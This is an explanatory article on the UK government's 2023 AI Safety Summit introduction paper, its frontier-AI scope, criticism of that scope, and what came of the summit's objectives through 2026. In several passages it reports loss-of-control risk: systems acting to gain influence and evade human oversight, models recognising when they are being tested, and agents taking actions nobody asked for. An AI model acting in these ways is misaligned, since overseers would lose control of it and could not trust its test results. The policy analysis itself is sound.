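# The UK's "AI Safety Summit: introduction" (September 2023) and the objectives of the Bletchley summit

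## What the paper is and how it came to be written

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* is a guidance paper, a few pages long, on what the first AI Safety Summit would discuss. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which organised the summit, published it on 25 September 2023. Governments, AI companies, academics and civil society groups then met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. DSIT used the paper to narrow the agenda to "frontier AI", roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and to two dangers: that someone would misuse such a model to do serious harm, and that people would lose control of an advanced system. The paper also lists five objectives for the summit and gives DSIT's reasons for leaving harms such as misinformation and discrimination mainly to other bodies.

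The paper is labelled "Guidance" on the government's website and has no legal force, so it did not oblige any company or foreign government to act. Its use was diplomatic. Invited governments and companies needed to know what the summit would discuss in order to decide whom to send and what to prepare. Because DSIT planned for only about 100 participants, most people interested in the subject would have to follow from outside, and they needed the same information.

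### The kinds of AI system involved

Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks. A chess program is a simple example. Others are AlphaGo, which the London company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaGo beat the world champion, but what it learned about Go does not help it with anything else. DSIT included this limitation in its glossary definition of narrow AI.

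A general-purpose system can do many different tasks. The best-known example in 2023 was ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022. It could translate a letter, write working computer code, summarise a long document and do well in school exams.

A "foundation model" is a model that developers train on a very large and mixed body of data, and that they or their customers then adapt to particular jobs. GPT-4, the model under the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023, is one. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the UK government's DSIT issued a week before the summit, describes the process. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous quantity of text and improves as it learns from its mistakes. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on carefully chosen examples, so that it behaves as they want or gets better at a speciality. Pre-training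 uses nearly all the computing power and is expensive, so a few rich companies make the best models and many smaller ones build products on top of them.

These terms overlap, and DSIT did not always use them consistently. GPT-4 is both a foundation model and a general-purpose one. In the discussion paper, DSIT classed DALL·E 3 as narrow AI alongside AlphaGo, although DALL·E 3 can generate an image of almost anything a user describes. In the body of the introduction paper, "narrow AI" sometimes means a particular use of the technology rather than a single-task system, as the glossary defines it. This makes the limits of the summit's scope harder to identify than necessary.

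### From the white paper to the summit

Six months before the introduction paper, the government's policy on AI made no special provision for the most capable models. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State in charge of DSIT, presented that policy to Parliament on 29 March 2023 in the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). A white paper sets out a UK government's plans, often ahead of legislation, but in this case ministers did not intend to legislate at first. Existing regulators would apply five principles in the sectors they already oversaw, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the means to contest a decision. They would regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so a chatbot that answers customers of an online clothes shop would not face the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis.

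This scheme fits narrow AI well, because a narrow system has a purpose that usually falls under a regulator, but it fits general-purpose models badly. Donelan's own foreword gives the example of people using the same chatbot technology to summarise an article or to get medical advice, at very different risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, quotes the government's answer in the white paper that foundation models deserved careful attention but specific action would be "premature".

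That answer was challenged almost immediately. ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by early 2023. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause on training runs larger than GPT-4's. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur who would soon run the government's AI taskforce. In May, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed existential risk with him and argued that the UK could lead an international summit on governing AI. The summit would examine these companies' models. A House of Lords committee had also proposed a summit in 2018, on the ethical use of AI.

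Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, while visiting Washington to meet President Biden. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the subject as the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", which left the scope very broad. Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare the summit, later explained to MPs why it was arranged so quickly, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected 10 to 100 times as much to be invested in the models of 2024, and neither governments nor the developers could tell in advance what such models would be able to do.

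Clifford was one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit. The government appointed them on 10 August to win over the leading AI countries and companies, according to its *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs people starting technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. His job as representative was temporary, and he went back to business the week after the summit. The other representative, Jonathan Black, was a civil servant on leave at Oxford. He had been deputy national security adviser and the UK's "sherpa" for the G7 and G20, the official who negotiates for a leader before a summit. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI in Downing Street, led the UK's whole approach to AI, including the summit, according to the Oxford Martin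 School's *Henry de Zoete*. The introduction is a DSIT paper with no named author, and Donelan was the minister responsible for it.

The focus narrowed over the summer. In the August announcement officials wrote of risks "especially at the frontier of development". On 4 September the UK government issued a press release that set out the five objectives and referred to risks "created or significantly exacerbated by the most powerful AI systems". In brief, the objectives were to agree on the risks, set up a process for international cooperation, work out what companies should do, find areas for joint research, and show how safe AI could do good. Donelan had held a round table with civil society groups the week before, and formal talks with countries and companies began with the release. On 7 September the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce, a team of experts with £100 million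 in funding, the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 19 September DSIT's ministers repeated the five objectives to both Houses in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

The introduction paper, published on 25 September, repeated the same list of objectives word for word, the third time the list had appeared that month. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) dates the objectives to 4 September and cites the press release for them. The paper's new material was the summit's scope and the reasons for it: a definition of frontier AI, the choice of misuse and loss of control, and the case for leaving wider societal harms to others.

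The summit's scope was also DSIT's largest departure from its position in March. In the white paper, it had declined to single out a technology, but now it was organising an international meeting mainly around one class of models, defined by their capabilities regardless of use. Because a summit makes no rules, the government could do this without abandoning the white paper.

### What is in it

The paper opens with the benefits of AI, such as drug discovery and faster cancer diagnosis, then quickly turns to risks that could "threaten global stability and undermine our values". DSIT argued that such risks are hard to predict because they depend on how a system's design, training data and uses interact. The summit would begin a conversation among a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area".

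The next section, on scope, contains the definition of frontier AI, a warning that models "many times more powerful" might arrive soon, and a diagram that sorts AI systems into those the summit would cover and those it would not. DSIT found no agreed definition of "AI safety" and settled on the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. These harms may be physical, psychological or economic, deliberate or accidental, and may fall on one person or on the whole world. This definition is far wider than the summit's agenda. Under it, a biased hiring tool is a safety problem, although not one the summit would concentrate on.

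The "Focus and objectives" section lists the two risks and the five objectives, with a paragraph between them on harms the summit set aside: misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation. DSIT wrote that it did not mean to minimise these harms, and that existing international processes and each country's own policies could best deal with them. For the UK, it pointed to the white paper, which has fairness as one of its five principles. But the principles had no statutory footing, and ministers had written that their initial approach, which relied on existing law, would create no new rights or routes to redress.

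The rest of the paper is mostly about who could take part. DSIT reported on the talks that Donelan, Clifford and Black had begun, and defended the limit of around 100 participants as necessary for a focused discussion (about 150 came). It listed four October events with outside bodies and online question sessions for the public. The paper ends with a glossary of five terms: AI, foundation model, frontier AI, narrow AI and mass automation. The glossary has no entry for misuse or loss of control, which is odd because the summit was about them, while mass automation was one of the subjects it left to others.

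DSIT revised the paper lightly before the summit. The log on the landing page, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists three updates: a new date for a LinkedIn session with Donelan, a summary of the engagement before the summit, and, on 31 October, a list of confirmed attendees. The September PDF, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, and the web version of 31 October have the same scope, two risks and objectives. By 31 October, DSIT had added a note saying that it and other departments had held more events than the four originally planned because so many people were interested. The note also pointed readers to the findings.

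It had also changed the definition of AI without recording this in the log. The PDF uses the white paper's wording, in which AI means "products and services" that are adaptable and autonomous. A system is adaptable because it learns patterns from data and may come to do things its programmers did not foresee, which makes its reasoning hard to explain. It is autonomous if it can make decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result. The October version replaces "products and services" with "software". This may only be tidying, but the new word suits the summit better. Governments and companies went on to agree at Bletchley on testing models before release, and a trained but unreleased model is software, though hardly a product or a service.

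### The forums already at work

DSIT's case for a narrow summit rested partly on other people's work. It named four international efforts on other risks and harms from AI:

- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of mostly wealthy countries that compares and coordinates their policies. It adopted its AI Principles in 2019, the first intergovernmental standard on AI according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, and the British white paper's five principles build on them.
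- The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) brings governments together with outside experts for research and pilot projects. The OECD (2020) announced its launch on 15 June 2020, with the UK among fifteen founding members, and the OECD (2024) joined it to its own AI work in July 2024.
- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
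- The Hiroshima AI Process is the work on AI that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began in the year of its May 2023 summit in that city. It includes projects on disinformation and the integrity of elections.

The press release of 4 September had a longer list, with the United Nations, the G20 and the bodies that write technical standards. DSIT gave no reason for the shorter list, but introduced it with "including", so the omissions may not be significant.

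When DSIT referred the wider harms to four existing processes in September 2023, only the Council of Europe was writing binding rules, and its treaty was still a draft. The OECD's principles were not binding, GPAI did research, and the G7 was working on voluntary measures. The first countries did not sign the Council of Europe's treaty until 5 September 2024, according to the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and a month later Albania became the 21st signatory (Council of Europe, 2026).

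## How the paper limited the summit to frontier AI, and why

### Which systems counted

The UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In autumn 2023 this meant mainly the large language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals Claude and Bard. The definition compares a model with the most advanced models of the day, and it sets no fixed level of ability and mentions no particular danger. GPT-4 therefore met the definition in November 2023 but would not meet it now, although its abilities have not changed.

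DSIT wrote that it was building on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors", without naming them. The most likely source is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper in which Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues used the term "frontier AI" for foundation models that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They chose the word "could" because they wanted safety measures to apply before anyone knew what a new model was able to do. They did not think the models then in use had reached this point, but they thought the next generation might. They gave three reasons for treating such models separately: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models can spread quickly.

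Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), reserves the term for models that "exceed" the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, this excludes every model already on the market. DSIT's wording, "match or exceed", included the companies' current products again. Not everyone noticed the difference. The Gradient Institute (2023), an Australian research body, said the models behind ChatGPT were not frontier AI, but the UK government's October discussion paper gave them as examples of it.

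By then the government had also used the word "frontier" for one of its own teams, renaming the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Ministers told Parliament that the new name reflected the team's work on systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security". Anderljung and colleagues had written of "severe risks to public safety and global security", so the government probably adopted the phrase along with the term.

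DSIT made one exception to the summit's focus on general-purpose models, for narrow AI with dangerous capabilities. It reasoned that nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be, and that a general system might use narrow ones as tools. In biology, for example, a specialised program such as RFdiffusion can design new proteins, and DSIT warned in the discussion paper that a language model could operate such programs and make them easier for other people to use. Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow models out, although they knew of researchers who had set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons and got more than 40,000 candidate molecules. They reasoned that people who build such a system intend the harm or can foresee it, so more targeted laws would suit it better.

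A diagram in the September PDF sorts AI systems into four groups. The UK government used it again in the discussion paper and described it there in words:

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | Low-risk systems |
| General-purpose AI | Frontier AI, such as the most advanced language models | Foundation models behind the frontier |

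The paper includes a narrow system if it is dangerous, but a general one only if it is among the most capable. A foundation model two years behind the leaders is out of scope, even if anyone can download it and it is capable enough to be used for fraud. A general model also drops out of scope when better ones arrive, even though it has not become any safer.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on data and AI, had made a similar complaint in July about the companies' term "frontier model". He called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The charge of exclusion is fair to the Forum's wording but only partly fair to DSIT's, which covered the best existing models. Under either definition, the set of frontier models does change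 over time. This matters little for a two-day meeting, where officials mainly need to know whom to invite, but it is a serious problem for a law, because a company has to be able to tell whether the law applies to it. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their own definition was too imprecise for regulation. When the European Union legislated, it used a numerical threshold. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the first version of its test covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

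### Which risks counted

The UK government listed cases of misuse in which new AI capabilities help "a bad actor" to mount biological or cyber attacks, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. It described loss of control much more vaguely, mentioning only advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions", without saying what might go wrong.

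The UK government did not properly explain loss of control until its October discussion paper, which describes two ways it could happen. In one, people hand over increasingly important decisions because AI makes them more cheaply or better, until taking them back is too difficult. In the other, a system acts to increase its own influence and reduce human control. The system would need a disposition to do this, which could come from someone's instructions or from a goal that its developers did not intend training to give it. It would also need enough ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. DSIT judged that the systems of 2023 lacked this ability, and reported that experts disagreed strongly about whether later ones would ever be a danger.

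These two risks are a small part of what DSIT itself called AI safety, which took in harm of almost any kind to anyone. An account by two Ada Lovelace Institute researchers gives a sense of how much the summit left out. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, published on 7 September, sorted the harms into four groups:

- Accidental harms come from systems that fail or behave unexpectedly, as when a self-driving car crashes or a program sifting job applications discriminates.
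- Misuse harms come from people using AI maliciously, for example to generate misinformation.
- Supply chain harms come from the way companies make AI, and include poor working conditions, environmental damage and the improper use of personal data or copyrighted work.
- Structural harms come from AI changing society, for example by concentrating economic power or by weakening democratic institutions.

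DSIT's agenda covered the more extreme forms of misuse. On this account, loss of control is partly an accidental harm, at the opposite end of the range from a car crash. The agenda left out supply chain harms and included structural harms only where people might hand over too much to machines.

This kind of gap is common in the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observed that researchers tend to define AI safety as preventing harm from AI but in practice use the term for preventing catastrophes caused by future systems. They argued for keeping the broad definition and judging each piece of work by how much harm it would prevent. DSIT could accept both recommendations and still defend its agenda, since one meeting cannot deal with every problem the definition covers, but it needed good reasons for choosing these two.

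### Four cases

The paper limited the summit to risks of misuse and loss of control from frontier AI or dangerous narrow AI. It excluded any of these risks that DSIT had left to other forums.

| Case | System | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to plan a biological attack | Frontier model or biological design tool | Misuse, named in the paper | In |
| An advanced system evades attempts to correct it | Frontier model | Loss of control | In |
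| A hiring tool marks down women | Usually narrow and low-risk | Bias, left to other forums | Out |
| A group floods an election with AI-made falsehoods | Frontier model or an older one | Misuse, but also misinformation | Unclear |

A biological attack is the clearest case and the main reason for the narrow AI exception, but the evidence was thin at the time. DSIT noted in the discussion paper that no study had yet properly compared a language model's help with what an attacker could find by searching the web.

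The hiring tool is out of scope because neither the system nor the harm is covered. If the employer sifts applications with GPT-4 instead, the system is in scope but the harm still isn't. The UK government then made this distinction less clear in its discussion paper, which said that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system is doing something its developers did not intend. The introduction describes loss of control as involving systems that people want aligned with their values and intentions, and a biased model is not aligned with them either. DSIT is very unlikely to have meant to include bias through this wording, but the wording does not exclude it.

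Election disinformation is harder to classify. A group that sets out to deceive voters is a bad actor with new capabilities, which sounds like misuse, but DSIT listed "misinformation" among the issues for other forums. The discussion paper suggests an answer by classing deliberate disinformation as misuse and the unintended spread of falsehoods as a societal harm. On that reading, the summit would cover election disinformation made with a leading model but not with an older one, although voters would see much the same thing.

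Clifford took a broader view of AI safety after the summit. When the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him a week later whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, he said it was, and put electoral interference and misinformation in the same category. He also said it was still an open question how far bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues, and that he expected "fierce international debate" about it.

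### Whether others had the wider harms in hand

DSIT's main argument was that other bodies were already dealing with bias, misinformation and mass automation, so the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative". DSIT relied on international forums and the UK's white paper to address those issues.

*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, shows a weakness in the international part of the argument. British officials justified a new meeting partly by saying that the G7, the OECD and GPAI either concentrated on other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the three. Their absence from those bodies was a good reason to hold a summit, but it also counts against leaving bias and job losses to the same bodies.

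An EU official suggested that the summit itself duplicated the G7's work on AI. According to PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, the official told reporters, "We thought that with the G7 process, we were well covered," and added that such a conference might not have been needed.

Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, pointed out that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes", as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Ministers had intended this. Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technologies, defended the plan before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, arguing that Britain's existing regulators had wide powers and were using them. The Information Commissioner had taken at least two significant enforcement actions over AI and personal data, the medicines and competition regulators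 were working on AI, and the Online Safety Act had just become law. "The gap has been on the safety side," Mian said, meaning that the state had little ability of its own to test a powerful model before its release and had to rely on the developers' tests.

Greg Clark, the committee's chair, tested this with the example of deepfakes, realistic AI-made pictures or recordings of things that never happened. He asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop them from disrupting an election. Mian did not know, and said the department was considering the question for its response to the white paper consultation. Clark thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if no regulator needed any change to its powers. He also noted that a voluntary scheme for public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms had produced only six reports in more than a year.

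Clifford replied that, outside frontier models, AI changes the scale of a problem more than its kind. He argued that if the Electoral Commission can act against a doctored photograph, it can act against a deepfake, though it may lack the staff and skills. That is plausible, but Clifford had just said that he knew nothing about the Commission. Clark answered that the government should check the Commission's powers rather than assume them. Clark had the stronger argument on this point, because DSIT had said publicly that domestic policy would deal with these harms, and six weeks later it could not say whether a key regulator was equipped for one of the best known of them.

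### Capability and context

The argument from speed was stronger. Clifford set it out for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, starting from his forecast of 10 to 100 times the investment in 2024. More investment generally produces more capable models, with abilities that nobody can foresee. Companies make these models available to almost anyone, including people who wish to do harm, and companies would have less and less time to check them. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, which Clifford thought was possible only because it had no serious competitor at the time.

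According to the UK government's discussion paper, the computing power used to train leading systems had grown 55-million-fold in a decade. Researchers can predict quite well how much extra computing power will improve a model's guesses at the next word, and its average score across many tasks tends to improve too. But they cannot predict how much a particular skill will improve, such as finding a flaw in software.

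DSIT was right that AI was advancing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing, confirms that capabilities kept improving. But rapid progress alone does not justify prioritising misuse and loss of control over other risks. Clifford himself told MPs that the next models might amplify existing problems, such as bias and misinformation, so much that the problems became different in kind. If so, rapid progress was also a reason to discuss those problems.

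Davies and Birtwistle made the more basic objection that risk depends closely on where and how people use a system, not only on its capabilities. A model far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm when an organisation puts it to a new use without testing it there or consulting those affected. They also warned that defining safety mainly by extreme risks would mean ignoring systems already doing damage and focusing on dangers that were still speculative.

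The government's answer was that the state would test the most powerful models and regulators would oversee their uses. Clifford thought this was fairer to small firms, which cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on building a model and need to know that the one they buy is safe. The arrangement meets the objection about context, provided that the regulators have adequate powers and that the testers share their findings with them. The second condition was as uncertain as the first. The American government had announced that its own safety institute would give regulators technical guidance on matters such as discrimination. When asked whether the British institute would do the same, Mian said it was too early to give a definite answer.

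### A small meeting

DSIT also wanted a small and focused discussion, and the UK government promised that its wider engagement would cover the other issues. These are sensible reasons to narrow the agenda, but they don't favour frontier AI over other subjects, since a hundred people could equally have spent two days on elections. Davies and Birtwistle had argued that people differ on which harms seem most significant, and asked "safety for whom, and from what?" DSIT was inviting people who already worked on frontier AI, so they were likely to find its choice reasonable.

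Frontier AI probably appealed to the government partly because the UK, with a smaller economy than the EU or the US, could lead on a subject that neither had yet made its own. PoliticsHome reported that the government saw frontier risk as a gap in knowledge that the UK could fill, because the EU and the US had already begun to shape regulation of the industry. DSIT's introduction paper does not give this reason, but the reason fits the rest of the paper's case.

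The summit's agenda was broader than the one in the paper. Birtwistle told PoliticsHome that the original proposal had been "very much about existential risk and biosecurity" and had widened over the summer, after feedback, to include misinformation on a scale that could affect democracy. One round table at Bletchley covered the risks of integrating AI into society. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it opened with a demonstration of a model that gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the person asking was working class. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government recorded "substantive discussion" of wider effects on society, but said participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

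### Whether industry set the terms

Some critics thought the summit's scope came from AI companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they argued that talk of frontier AI let developers delay regulation and keep it from covering their current products. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights group, told PoliticsHome that the government was allowing businesses that profit from AI "to set the UK's agenda".

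There is evidence that AI companies had some influence on the summit's scope. The heads of three leading AI companies had urged Sunak in May to hold a summit. Infosecurity Magazine credited the term "frontier AI" to OpenAI. That is too simple, but the July paper had six lead authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. Four companies then used the word "frontier" in the name of their Forum. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described the Forum as possibly the first true AI lobby. The agenda also left out several harms for which the developers would have had to answer, such as their use of copyrighted work and their market power.

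There is also evidence to the contrary. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and considered licences for frontier models and a regulator with powers to punish. DSIT's definition covered the products that the Forum's wording left out. Yoshua Bengio, an academic and one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, shared the companies' concern about loss of control. In the discussion paper, DSIT also treated concentrated market power as something that could make other risks worse.

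Clifford rejected the charge of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the summit put the burden of safety testing on a few very large corporations and spared small firms. But the companies had accepted that burden voluntarily, and Clifford conceded in the same session that they could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

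The companies very probably supplied some of the vocabulary and helped persuade the Prime Minister that a summit was worth holding. The public evidence does not show that they chose the two risks, or that the summit's narrow scope shielded them from rules they would otherwise have faced. Ministers had already decided against new legislation in March, before the word "frontier" had caught on.

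## The five objectives and what came of each

DSIT set no measure of success for any of its five objectives. Four name an outcome, such as "a shared understanding" or "a forward process", without specifying who should produce it or when, and the fifth is a showcase. Such loose objectives are easy to meet, and the government soon announced that the Bletchley Declaration, the statement that countries agreed on the first day, "fulfils key summit objectives", as McCarron recorded in *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*. A harder test is whether the summit produced something that would not otherwise have existed, and whether it still matters three years later. The Chair's Summary is of limited help here, because in it the UK government reported on the first objective together with the second, and the third with the fourth.

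### A shared understanding of the risks

DSIT wanted the participants to agree on the risks of frontier AI and the need for action. A week before the summit, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* explained that a shared view of the risks could "inform how nations manage them". An agreed text would therefore meet the objective only in a narrow sense, and governments would still have to act on it.

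The summit produced a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, agreed to it, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The participants adopted almost all of DSIT's scope, including its definition of frontier AI and its two risks, and accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They went further than DSIT on one point, expressing concern that frontier systems may amplify disinformation.

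The G7, the OECD and GPAI could not have produced this agreement, because China belonged to none of them. It is the clearest example of a result that the summit itself caused. But the wording is cautious. Risks "may arise", and countries will act on them "as appropriate", so governments could accept it whether they thought catastrophe was likely or remote.

Participants in the discussions behind the Declaration disagreed widely about loss of control. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the round table on the subject. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the chairs, participants considered current systems "relatively easily controlled" because they needed a human to prompt them, usually failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and could do little in the real world. Nobody knew whether developers could ever build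 a system able to evade human oversight. The group still thought stronger action might be suitable in the near term, possibly even a pause in some parts of frontier development.

To give the subject a firmer basis, DSIT commissioned a "State of the Science" report from Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. The report became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

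In the 2026 edition, Bengio and his co-authors found that the evidence on misuse had become much more concrete. General-purpose systems could give expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI in their operations. On loss of control, the authors judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

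The House of Lords Library has noted that experts still disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. The three reasons for calm in 2023 are nevertheless much weaker now. Companies sell AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little prompting, and British government testers have found some of them taking actions that nobody asked for, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

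The British government's view had changed sharply by the end of November 2026. Its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. The institute believed that, on the current course, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". Burnham read this to a parliamentary committee, and one of its members published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On misuse, Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported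 more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

DSIT chose two risks in 2023 that its successors now take more seriously than it did. The shared understanding has lasted in the sense that a report with international backing still appears and governments still use its categories. Agreement on what to do about the risks has developed much more slowly.

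### A process for working together

The second objective was "a forward process" for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including ways to support national and international rules. This required at least one more meeting, and the UK government reported that Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit a year later.

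Both follow-up summits took place, in Seoul in May 2024 and, a few months late, in Paris in February 2025. Leaders met again in New Delhi in February 2026. The series clearly exists because of Bletchley, and it has continued through changes of government in London and Washington. However, later hosts chose broader themes, so the continued meetings do not mean that collaboration on frontier safety has also continued.

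More of that collaboration has taken place between technical bodies. In the Declaration, countries resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their safety institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". China has never been a member.

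Chinese and Western researchers do meet elsewhere. An exchange in Singapore in May 2026 led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Its steering committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. They took part in a personal capacity. This probably made the exchange easier to arrange, but it also means that the exchange did not commit any government to anything.

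Britain intends to take AI safety to the G20, the group of large economies whose presidency it holds in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, built on four "guardrails": people keep control of AI, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check on them, and AI serves the public good. China and the United States, which both attended Bletchley, are G20 members. If the plan works, the process that DSIT began outside the established forums will continue inside one of them. Burnham called it "the start of a new conversation", though it comes three years and three more summits after Bletchley.

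### What companies should do

Under the third objective, the summit was to identify "appropriate measures" for individual organisations to take. DSIT did most of this work before the summit. On 27 October 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published their safety policies, and the government published a catalogue of possible practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. *Emerging processes* says explicitly that the government was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", even though the objective was about what companies *should* do.

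Companies began publishing protocols for severe risks in September 2023, before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A developer uses such a protocol to explain how it will test a model for these risks and what it will do if it finds them, such as improving its security against theft or delaying release. METR is a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The summit gave companies a deadline and an audience, which probably made more of them publish sooner.

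At the round table that Donelan chaired on the first day, participants concluded that the policies had to improve "in months, not years" and were "just the baseline", not a replacement for regulation. At Seoul, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework before the Paris summit, set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Four more companies joined later, but by December 2025, METR counted only twelve companies with a published policy. The twelve did not include Inflection, one of the original seven, or the French company Mistral.

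Publishing a policy is also an easy standard to meet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mistral and xAI had both joined the session on safety testing at Bletchley, and METR counted xAI among the companies that had published a policy. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it is a strict judge, but it did not fail every company. Anthropic came first, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth.

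New voluntary promises continue to appear. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs conferences, published ten Dumfries House Principles on AI, which grew out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland in September. Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans should always stay in control of it. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as signatories, but says it is not yet known whether the principles bind them. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports only that company representatives attended the launch and took part in the confidential talks behind the text. The principles give developers less guidance than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to set thresholds.

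The American government has been more specific. Its AI task force has given companies until 31 December 2026 to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and until the end of January to establish internal controls and independent compliance committees. These deadlines come from a joint commitment made in September 2026, and LaCasse found no stated penalty for missing them.

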